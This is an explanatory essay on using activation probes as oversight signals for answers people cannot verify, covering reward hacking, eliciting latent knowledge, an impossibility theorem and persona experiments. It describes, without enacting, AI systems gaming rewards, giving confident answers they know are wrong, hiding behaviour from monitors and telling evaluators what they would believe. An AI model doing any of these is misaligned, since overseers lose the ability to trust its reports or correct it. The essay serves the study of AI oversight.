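# Can a model's internal activations supply oversight signals for answers humans cannot check?

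## The problem of uncheckable answers and the proposal to use probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether a claim in it is true, from the numbers a language model computes internally while processing the text. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the simplest kind, the linear probe, in 2016 as a tool for studying neural networks. Developers have since used probes as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google uses them in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A newer proposal is to use probe scores to oversee answers that people cannot check, either by showing the score beside the answer as a measure of confidence or by using it as a reward in training.

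### Why training needs a signal of quality

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token and samples one. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, then train it to produce answers that people want. Much of this second stage is reinforcement learning. The model, which researchers now call the policy, writes several answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely.

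That number is the algorithm's only feedback. The policy becomes correct more often if the number tracks correctness, but if it tracks something that tends to accompany correctness, such as a confident tone or a plausible citation, the policy gets better at producing that. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

People cannot grade millions of answers by hand, so developers use models instead. One is a judge, a language model that reads the text of an answer and scores it. Another is a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) point out in *Features as Rewards* that many scoring rules fit a limited set of comparisons, and that a large reward model can learn one that fails on new answers.

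Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect supervision to become harder as the gap between the system's ability and the overseer's widens. One of their examples is a system that gives confident answers that pass human scrutiny, even though it has information showing they are wrong. A reward based on human approval would reinforce those answers.

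### Answers a machine can check, answers that cost a lot to check, and answers nobody can check

A program can check a formal proof written in a language such as Lean step by step and accept or reject it, so a policy can write a million proofs and get an exact mark on each. The program does not check whether the stated theorem is the one the user had in mind, but a person can check that with much less work than reading the proof. Computer code is almost as easy to check because tests can run automatically, though they cover only some of what a program might do.

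Every factual claim in a biography can be checked, but the work is slow. At five minutes a claim, a biography with sixty claims would take a person five hours. Prasad and colleagues quote part of a model-written biography of the actress Grace Kelly that calls her mother "Margaret Mae Murray, a former showgirl" and sets her childhood theatricals at an estate named "Kylemore Manor". Both details are invented, and neither looks any odder than the true ones around them. To label claims as right or wrong for training a probe, they had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, pick out the factual claims in answers like this one and check them by web search. Their dataset has about 20,000 questions, so at sixty claims per answer, a single pass would require about 1.2 million checks.

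Now suppose the model has to say which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Nobody can look this up. Carrying out both projects would take months and might still not settle the question, since much safety research depends on guesses about what future systems will be like. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) builds a benchmark from such judgements. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

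At first, one researcher's preference matched that of a colleague outside the discussion 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, but only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated expert accuracy on these pairs at 77%. The models they tested scored between about 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest and was the only model above the range that guessing would explain on so few pairs. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were at the frontier on general benchmarks of agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks on its own.

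The 77% "accuracy" is the rate at which other experts agreed with the expert who supplied the label, and nobody knows how often any of them was right. Commenters on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong also objected that the researchers had a discussion and the models did not, and that roughly ten minutes per proposal is too little for a considered opinion. The team replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Part of the models' failure also looks like bias, because when both proposals answered the same prompt, models gave too much weight to how well each one fitted it. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts.

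Models look much stronger on research when the results can be scored. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight fixed research problems and measured how much computation they needed to match the best human expert on each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found better remedies for ten measurable alignment failures than 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. These tasks differ from choosing between proposals, so the contrast with TASTE proves little by itself. It does fit a simple explanation, that developers can use a score to train and select models where one exists, and that skill at scored research carries over only partly, if at all, to unscored research.

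Prasad and colleagues use "open-ended" both for behaviour that is too expensive to verify and for behaviour that is infeasible to verify. The distinction matters when judging the evidence on probes, because an experimenter can find out whether a probe was right only if someone eventually checks the answer. Most experiments so far therefore use answers that are expensive but possible to check, and applying their results to uncheckable answers requires extrapolation.

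### Activations and the linear probe

A language model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token, every layer takes in a list of numbers, alters it and passes it on. The list at one layer for one token is called an activation, and in current models it has thousands of entries. The last layer's list determines the probabilities for the next token. The entries are a product of training, and no one assigned them meanings.

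A linear probe turns an activation into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·z + b)

Here z is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·z multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The number b is added to this sum, and sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Geometrically, w defines a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far z lies along it.

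A passage has many tokens, and therefore many activations. The basic probe in Kramár et al. averages w·z over all of them, then adds b. More elaborate designs, such as attention probes, learn which tokens to weight more heavily.

To train the probe, the experimenter runs labeled texts through the language model, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b to reduce the average cross-entropy loss. The loss is −log p for a claim labeled "right" and −log(1 − p) for one labeled "wrong". A probe that gives 0.9 to a claim has a loss of 0.11 if the claim is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident errors have the most influence on training. The language model does not change. If an activation has 4,000 entries, the probe has only 4,001 numbers to learn. Prasad and colleagues count this as an advantage over a full reward model, because such a small classifier can express far fewer wrong rules.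 But it can still learn a wrong rule. If all the claims labeled "right" in the training set came from encyclopedias and all those labeled "wrong" came from forum posts, a probe could score well by detecting the source.

Running a probe takes very little extra computation when the model has already computed the activations while writing or reading the text. In detecting cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues' best probes roughly matched classifiers built from whole language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when a language model handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least confident. For factual claims, Prasad and colleagues report that their probes cost about 90 times less per reward than their grader. The two ratios are not directly comparable because the baselines differ. The reward probes also read activations from a fixed copy of the starting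 model, which has to process the policy's text as well. Neither figure includes the cost of labels, which are the expensive part for biographies and can only be opinions for choices between research proposals.

### AUROC, precision and recall

Suppose a probe scores six claims. The four right ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two wrong ones get 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing every right claim with every wrong one makes eight pairs. The right claim has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is the share of pairs in the correct order, here 7/8 or about 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

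To act on the scores, someone has to choose a threshold. A threshold of 0.65 accepts three claims, all of them right. Precision, the share of accepted claims that are right, is then 100%, and recall, the share of right claims that are accepted, is 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 accepts five claims, four of them right, so precision falls to 80% and recall rises to 100%. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the threshold.

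It also does not depend on how common errors are, which can mislead. Suppose the probe's task is now to find wrong claims, so a wrong claim counts as a positive. The probe flags five in every six wrong claims and one in every ten correct claims. In a biography with 30 wrong claims out of 60, it flags 25 wrong claims and 3 correct ones, a precision of 89%. In a biography with 6 wrong claims out of 60, the same probe flags 5 wrong claims and about 5 correct ones, so its precision falls to about 50%.

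Prasad and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.94 for their four probes, measured against the Gemini grader's labels. These values are high, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would not change the AUROC but would ruin calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

### The proposal as five premises

The basic idea, as Prasad and colleagues put it, is that if the confidence read from a model's activations correlates with the truth, it can replace an expensive grader. They tested this on false claims in long answers, where web search could supply labels. Extending the idea to answers that nobody can check requires a longer argument with five premises.

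1. *Activations carry information about whether the answer is right.* A model that predicts text about the world has a use for tracking what is true, and Prasad and colleagues cite work in which models represented a concept internally that they could not put into words accurately. Where the model has no relevant information, there is nothing for a probe to read.
2. *A probe trained on the available labels reads that information in answers nobody can label.* This is easy-to-hard transfer, and it can fail on much smaller steps. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, in a field with good labels throughout.
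3. *Its readings combine, over a long answer, into sound probabilities.* Sixty claims that are each 98% likely to be right leave about a 30% chance that all of them are, and that is only if the errors are independent.
4. *It tells overseers something that asking the model, or a judge, does not.*
5. *The signal survives being used as a reward.* Shah and colleagues advise caution about training on a monitor at all, because the system may learn to hide the bad behaviour where the aim was to remove it.

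How much of this has to hold depends on the use.

| Use of the score | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Choosing which answers experts should look at first | 1, 2 and 4; a rough ordering is enough |
| Showing a confidence figure for a long answer | 1 to 4 |
| Rewarding a policy for whole answers | 1 to 5 |

Rewarding single claims requires only a weaker version of premise 3, since nobody has to weigh one false claim against ten true ones. Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts falls between displaying scores and using them as a reward. It leaves the policy unchanged, but the highest of a hundred scores is more likely to be an overestimate than an ordinary score is, so some of the pressure described in premise 5 already applies.

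How much Premise 4 matters also depends on whether anyone can check the answer. For a biography, a probe that merely reproduces the verdicts of a judge with web search is still worth having at a ninetieth of the price, and overseers can check a sample of claims to measure how often the probe is wrong. They have no such sample for a choice between two research proposals. A probe that reproduces a judge's verdict on the proposals only gives overseers the same doubtful opinion at a lower price.

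## What a probe reads: truth, the model's belief, or what people would believe

A probe learns from labels, and one set of labels can fit several properties equally well. Suppose a probe separates true claims from false ones perfectly on a set of easy examples, such as the capitals of countries. Its score could be tracking any of five things:

- *Truth*: the claim is true.
- *Model belief*: the model treats the claim as true.
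- *Evaluator belief*: a person judging the claim would think it true.
- *Character assertion*: the character that the model is playing, whether a helpful assistant or Aristotle, would assert the claim.
- *Resemblance*: the claim reads like text that is usually true.

Philosophers dispute whether a language model can literally believe anything, but "belief" can have a practical meaning. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses the word as shorthand for a truth probe's score combined with two behavioural tests. One checks whether the model stands by a claim it has made when challenged. The other checks whether the model reasons from the claim when answering a question that depends on it. Of these measures, only the behavioural tests can be used to judge whether a probe reads belief, because including the probe's score would make it partly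 right by definition.

The five properties come apart on harder claims. The entries in this table are illustrative, and the evaluator is a person judging from memory.

| Claim | True | Model believes it | Evaluator would believe it | Character would assert it | Resembles true text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is the capital of Peru | no | no | no | no | no |
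| People use only a tenth of their brains | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| The Sun circles the Earth (model playing a scholar of 1500) | no | no | no | yes | no |
| A wrong birth year for a minor composer, which the model learned from a faulty web page | no | yes | unsure | yes | yes |

A probe trained on the two claims about Paris, or on a million claims like them, could have learned any of the columns.

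A probe used for oversight can realistically show, at best, what the model believes. Facts about the world affect a model's activations only through the text it learned from and the text in its prompt. If a model has learned the wrong birth year for someone, and nothing else it has learned conflicts with that year, its activations contain no sign of the error. A probe could still catch claims that the model writes but does not treat as true, and claims it is unsure about.

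### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera, and people would approve of the predicted video because it would still show a diamond on the pedestal.

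The predictor had to take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, so information about the tampering is somewhere in its computation. An obvious first attempt to extract it is to train a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People cannot label the complicated cases reliably, so they label simple ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. A linear probe is a very simple reporter, and training one on easy claims follows the same plan.

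Two different reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, fit these labels. Christiano and colleagues describe them by supposing that the predictor and the person each use a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person's has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then predicts what a person who saw them would conclude.

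A human evaluator labels each training scenario, and in the easy scenarios those labels are always correct. The direct translator, a reporter that gives the true answer, and the human simulator, a reporter that gives the answer the evaluator would give, therefore produce identical outputs on the whole training set. Their losses are also identical, because the loss depends only on outputs and labels. Adding more easy scenarios doesn't change this. The reporters first disagree when a fake diamond fools the evaluator, and in that scenario the evaluator would supply the wrong label.

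Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because training would then favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose evaluators mislabel 5 of 100 scenarios in a predictable way, perhaps because one camera angle always misleads them. A human simulator that gives probability 0.99 to whatever the evaluator will write has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.01. A direct translator that gives 0.99 to the truth has a loss of 0.24, almost all of it from the five mislabelled scenarios. Lowering its confidence to 0.95 only reduces the loss to 0.20.

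Evaluators made such mistakes in a 2017 experiment that Lang and Forré (2025) describe in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. An AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand, but people watching the video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose modelling what the evaluators believed they saw, so that their approval counts as evidence for grasping rather than hovering. That would correct the labels, but it requires a good enough model of the evaluators' beliefs, which is hard to get for answers they do not understand.

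Unlike the reporter in the thought experiment, a linear probe cannot work through a person's reasoning. It can therefore act as a human simulator only if the model has already computed what people would conclude and stored the result along some direction in its activations. A language model plausibly does this, because people wrote most of its training text and information about a writer's beliefs helps predict what they will write next.

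When answers are hard to check, experimenters can still test whether a probe tracks truth or popular opinion. They can choose claims that most people get wrong and a careful search corrects, such as the one about brains, and see how the probe scores them. This test cannot distinguish truth from the result of the most careful check available, which for the Grace Kelly biography was a larger model with web search. A probe that perfectly fitted the labels for the research proposals in TASTE would predict only what researchers think of proposals.

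Some proposals avoid the need for labels on the hard cases. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss pairs of worlds where the diamond is safe in one, and stolen in the other but made to appear safe by a hacked camera. Because the observations are identical, a human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, while a direct translator can give different answers. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary with what is happening in the world. But answers can vary for other reasons, and rewarding variation does not ensure that the reporter gives the right answer for each world. The center's later work on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* tries to use how the model produces its prediction to distinguish cases where the diamond appears safe because it is still there from cases where the camera has been hacked.

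### What the impossibility theorem proves

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of the argument about the diamond. They describe the world as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others, with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and reward. In one example, an agent receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so the reward cannot depend on it directly.

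An answer is *truthful* if it equals the actual value of the variable. It is *honest* if it is the value the agent considers most probable. In symbols, y is an honest answer about a variable Y if

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every alternative y′,

where o is what the agent observes and the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy is honest but not truthful when the linesman gets an offside call wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two notions coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the answer. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a way to train honesty.

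The agent earns reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, even if that guess is wrong. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always gives this guess an evaluation simulator, a broader term than "human simulator" because the evaluator could be a judge model or a search pipeline. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training *may* still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training procedure does not favor some of the agents that perform optimally in training over others.

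The proof of the result for perfect training labels compares two goals: giving the answer most likely to be true, and giving the answer the evaluator would agree with. For example, an agent might learn from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. If the engineer labels every training example correctly, an agent with either goal performs perfectly in training. Later the agent sees code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. It will say the code is wrong if it learned to predict correctness, but fine if it learned to predict the engineer's label. A training procedure that is indifferent between the two goals could have produced either agent.

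The result assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, although a model's concepts may not match ours. It also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes and that every question is about the value of one variable. The theorem about predictable mistakes further assumes that the best answer depends on circumstances and that answering affects nothing except the reward.

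The theorem relies mainly on its assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a procedure indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. So if one of the agents is dishonest, the developers cannot rule out getting that one. A training algorithm that strongly favoured honest agents would still count as indifferent if the developers did not know about the tendency. The theorem therefore rules out certainty that the agent is honest, but leaves open whether dishonest agents are common or rare.

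In one sense, methods that read activations fall outside the conclusion of Friedl and colleagues, who state it for training that depends only on behaviour and leave the use of interpretability to future work. Two agents can give the same answers with different activations, and a reward based on activations can treat them differently, so training is no longer indifferent between them.

However, the labels used to train the probe come from an evaluator. Suppose one direction in the activations tracks truth, another tracks what the evaluator would believe, and the two give equal scores on every training example. A probe could use either direction, or any weighted average of them, and have the same loss. Friedl and colleagues do not prove a theorem about this case, but the same ambiguity now arises in the probe rather than the policy. Resolving it takes evidence beyond the training labels, such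 as tests on claims where the two directions give different scores.

### Information that a model encodes and information that it uses

The human simulator started as a thought experiment, but researchers can test character assertion directly, because language models readily play people with false beliefs. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In character, the models affirmed 41–89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with a baseline of 3–6%. The truth probes' readings shifted towards "true" along with the answers.

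Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations to see whether they produced the answers. For a direction d of length 1, the standard way of doing this is to replace each activation z with

z′ = z − (d·z)d,

which leaves z unchanged except that it no longer has any component along d. If the persona changed the answers by changing the model's position along d, the effect should now vanish. It shrank by only 0–13%. To put that in concrete terms, suppose a model affirms 5% of the falsehoods normally and 65% in character, an effect of 60 percentage points. A 13% reduction takes away about 8 points, so the model still affirms 57%.

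The probe might have been reading the wrong place in the text, so Ghosh also tried one at the position where the model generates its answer. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and with light fine-tuning.

A property is *encoded* if a probe can predict it from the activations, and *used* if changing the encoding changes what the model does. For example, a car's speedometer encodes its speed, but holding the needle still does not slow the car. The truth directions in Ghosh's experiment similarly seem to encode truth without having much effect on what the model does.

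These results support only a cautious conclusion. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less confident of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The model may hold the same information in several places, in which case removing one copy would do little even if the model used all of them. Sturgeon and colleagues also cite earlier work that made models more truthful by pushing their activations along a truth direction. The findings are compatible, because pushing along a direction can change an answer even when the model doesn't normally depend on that direction.

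A monitor only needs the activations to encode the signal, even if the signal has no effect on the model's behavior. Ghosh's finding that the score followed the persona is more worrying. An overseer would want a low score when a model affirms that the Sun circles the Earth, but the score rose.

It is less clear how far the probe's score moves, because Sturgeon and colleagues found only small shifts from role-play. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B fifteen personas, including Darwin, and compared false claims that each persona would have accepted with false claims on the same topics that it would have rejected. One claim Darwin would have accepted was that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They scaled the probe so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 question-and-answer examples per persona made it play the personas convincingly,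 but raised the score of the false claims they would have accepted by only 0.05, to 0.43. True claims from the same era scored 0.86.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that role-play affected the probe's scores for a persona's own false beliefs differently from its scores for other falsehoods, in the direction expected if the probe partly followed the character. They read the score at the end of a statement in the user's turn, before the model began to reply, whereas Ghosh also read it where the answer appears. The score's meaning could well depend on where it is read.

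If fine-tuning added only 0.05 to reach 0.43, these claims already scored about 0.38 beforehand, far above ordinary falsehoods. Claims that educated people once believed tend to sound plausible, so part of the score may reflect their resemblance to true claims. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

Still, the scores were somewhat related to the beliefs the model showed in its behaviour. When challenged, the fine-tuned Llama stood by 14% of the persona's false beliefs and 65% of the true claims from the persona's era. Among the false beliefs, the rate rose from about 7% for those scoring one standard deviation below average to 27% for those one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 personas.

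Some kinds of training change more than what a model says. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. After such training, Llama's probe scores for falsehoods about historical evil, such as denials of atrocities, rose by 0.28. The model maintained its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 35% for ordinary truths. The score and the behaviour moved together, as we would expect if the probe reads model belief. Such a probe would mislead an overseer who wanted the truth, even though it was working properly. Deliberate lying, where a model's words depart from its beliefs, is a separate problem, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about those beliefs.

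### Objections from philosophy

The discussion so far has assumed that a model has something like beliefs for a probe to find. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) say that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. They argue that keeping track of what is true can help a system with other goals, including predicting text, so they reject the argument that a system trained to predict text has no use for truth. But they think beliefs are unusually hard to measure in language models and that, for conceptual reasons, probes are unlikely to succeed even if the beliefs exist.

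A language model's beliefs are harder to infer than a person's, partly because the model produces only tokens. People reveal their beliefs through a wide range of actions, such as taking an umbrella, moving the picnic and bringing in the washing when they expect rain. Context adds to the difficulty because everything in a prompt, and everything missing from it, is evidence about what kind of text should come next, so no prompt can reveal what the model "really" thinks apart from any role. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this with a dispute over the framing effects that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in human choices, in which some economists argued that the subjects had reasonably drawn information from what the experimenters said and left out.

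Reading activations does not avoid the problem of context, because the prompt shapes them too, as Ghosh's scholar of 1500 illustrates. A defender of probes can reply that experimenters can vary the context. If a claim gets a low score when the model plays an assistant, a historian and a hostile critic, the result is less likely to depend on any one character. Testing whether the model stands by a claim and reasons from it also widens the range of behaviour, though all of it is still text. These replies turn the objection into a demanding standard for evidence, but they do not fully answer it, because a probe could pass every test on claims we can check and still track what evaluators would believe on the rest.

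Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, attacks from logic. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a complete definition of its own truth. Jansma applies the idea to probes with this sentence:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

A probe that labels every sentence TRUE or FALSE must mislabel the sentence "The probe scores this sentence FALSE." If the sentence is true, the probe scores it FALSE and is wrong. If it is false, the probe scores it TRUE and is also wrong. English can describe any probe we can define, so there is a sentence like this for every such probe, however complicated the classifier.

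Allowing degrees of truth helps with the simplest paradox. If "This sentence is not true" has truth score x, it must also have truth score 1 − x, so x = 1/2. But no score is consistent for "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5". A score below 0.5 would make the sentence completely true, so it should score 1, while a score of 0.5 or more would make it completely false, so it should score 0. We can avoid the contradiction by forbidding statements with sharp thresholds, but then the language can no longer express some ordinary claims about scores.

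Jansma also ran a small demonstration on the model Qwen3.5-4B. A probe trained on 120 labeled sentences classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly, and its only mistakes were on arithmetic. Its scores for paradoxical sentences were erratic, but it scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately, so self-reference alone was not the cause.

The argument rules out a perfect truth detector, whether that is a probe, a human expert, a judge model or anything else that has to answer "true" or "false" to every sentence of English. It has very little bearing on text that makes no claims about probe scores, such as a biography of Grace Kelly. Similarly, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers still prove that particular programs stop. Jansma accepts that truth probes work surprisingly well in simple cases.

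A probe can be useful for oversight even if we haven't defined truth or belief. Suppose 6 of the 60 claims in a biography are wrong. Checking ten claims at random will uncover one error on average. If checking the ten claims the probe scores lowest uncovers four, the probe is useful, whether it reads model belief, resemblance or a mixture.

When humans cannot check an answer, the case for using a probe depends on what the probe reads. A probe that tracks the model's belief could reveal that a model does not believe its own research proposal. If the probe instead tracks what evaluators would believe, it would pass any proposal that would convince them.

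## Whether a probe trained on checkable answers works on uncheckable ones

Nobody can reliably label an uncheckable answer, so researchers have tried two ways of training a probe without such labels. In easy-to-hard transfer, they train the probe on examples that people can check and apply it to harder ones. In unsupervised search, they use unlabeled hard examples to look for a direction in the activations that has the properties truth should have.

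### What easy and hard answers must have in common

In easy-to-hard transfer, the probe learns its weights w and constant b from easy examples. It will rank hard answers well only if the model still computes whether a hard answer is right, represents the result along roughly the same direction w, and represents nothing else along that direction that outweighs it. If overseers want probabilities as well as a ranking, b must also work for hard answers.

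Suppose an activation has just two entries. One is +1 for right claims and −1 for wrong ones. The other is +1 for a confident tone and −1 for a hesitant one. In the easy examples, every right claim sounds confident and every wrong one hesitant, so a probe that gives both entries a weight of 1 scores right claims 2 and wrong claims −2. Its AUROC is 1. If tone is unrelated to truth in the hard examples, and half the claims sound confident, the AUROC falls to 0.88. If every wrong claim sounds confident and every right one hesitant, the two entries cancel and the AUROC is 0.5. A probe with slightly more weight on tone would then rank every wrong claim above every right one, for an AUROC of 0. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore usually means that the probe has found a real pattern that is reversed in the new examples.

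A "hard" answer may take a person a long time to check, take the model many steps to work out, or look unlike anything the model saw in training. Claims in a biography take a long time to check, but the model may need to recall only one fact for each. A judgement about research proposals may be hard in all three senses. An experiment that varies only one kind of difficulty is weak evidence about the others.

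### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method based on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and takes an activation from the model for each. Because the two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, CCS removes the effect of the word by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No".

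A linear probe then gives the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to reduce this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would accept a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. The second term, the confidence loss, is zero when at least one of the probabilities is 0, and on its own it would accept a probe that calls every text false. This is how the terms work out for the pair about cats:

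| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85 and the answer is yes. A probe that gives 0.2 and 0.9 instead has the same loss but would answer no. CCS can therefore sort texts into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group is the true one. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate on the test labels, though they also sketched a way to choose between them without labels.

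CCS was 71.2% accurate across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. It also stayed accurate when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. For one model, these prompts lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In a companion post on how this work fits into AI alignment, Burns hoped that such methods might recover "superhuman beliefs", since they do not depend on what people can label.

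However, a probe can also minimize this loss by tracking something other than truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe that sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question mentions an animal, and reverses them when it does not, is perfectly consistent and confident. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express many of them, and which one training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations.

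Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and had the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla classify each review as positive or negative. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt described an expert called Alice and gave her opinion of each review. CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on improving CCS, reports that the method's results can vary widely between runs, datasets and models.

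### Evidence that probes transfer

Probes trained with labels on simple statements have done better. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on short factual statements about six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and inventors. They then tested the probes on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions for which Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own answers. The probes transferred to both, and on MMLU they generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself. Clean labels on easy statements were apparently more useful than a modest number of labels on the target task.

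For TriviaQA, Bao and colleagues kept only the answers to which the probe gave a probability above 0.5 of being correct. This kept 80.26% of the answers and raised accuracy from 55.29% to 64.06%, so only about 20% of the rejected answers were right. The filter removed about a third of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. It would help someone choose which answers to check, but more than a third of the answers it kept were still wrong.

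The results also depended on the model. In a separate test, Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and applied them to negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B and worked on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, although a probe needed only an AUROC above 0.5, the level of chance, to count as working. They note that their experiments cover only short answers, and that the probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. This overlap is a problem for uncheckable answers, because a probe that captures it may not distinguish what is true from what is widely believed.

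*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tests how to train a probe when a developer has thousands of examples of good behaviour but very few verified examples of bad behaviour (the positives). On spam and dishonesty detection, with only one to ten positives, probes trained on all the available negatives had AUROCs about 0.05 higher on average than probes trained on equal numbers of each. The extra negatives gave no clear benefit when the spam was text messages instead of emails. Doubling the positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but using synthetic examples to multiply the positives by ten or twenty made the probes worse. A shortage of labels therefore need not prevent a probe from working, at least for concepts as simple as spam.

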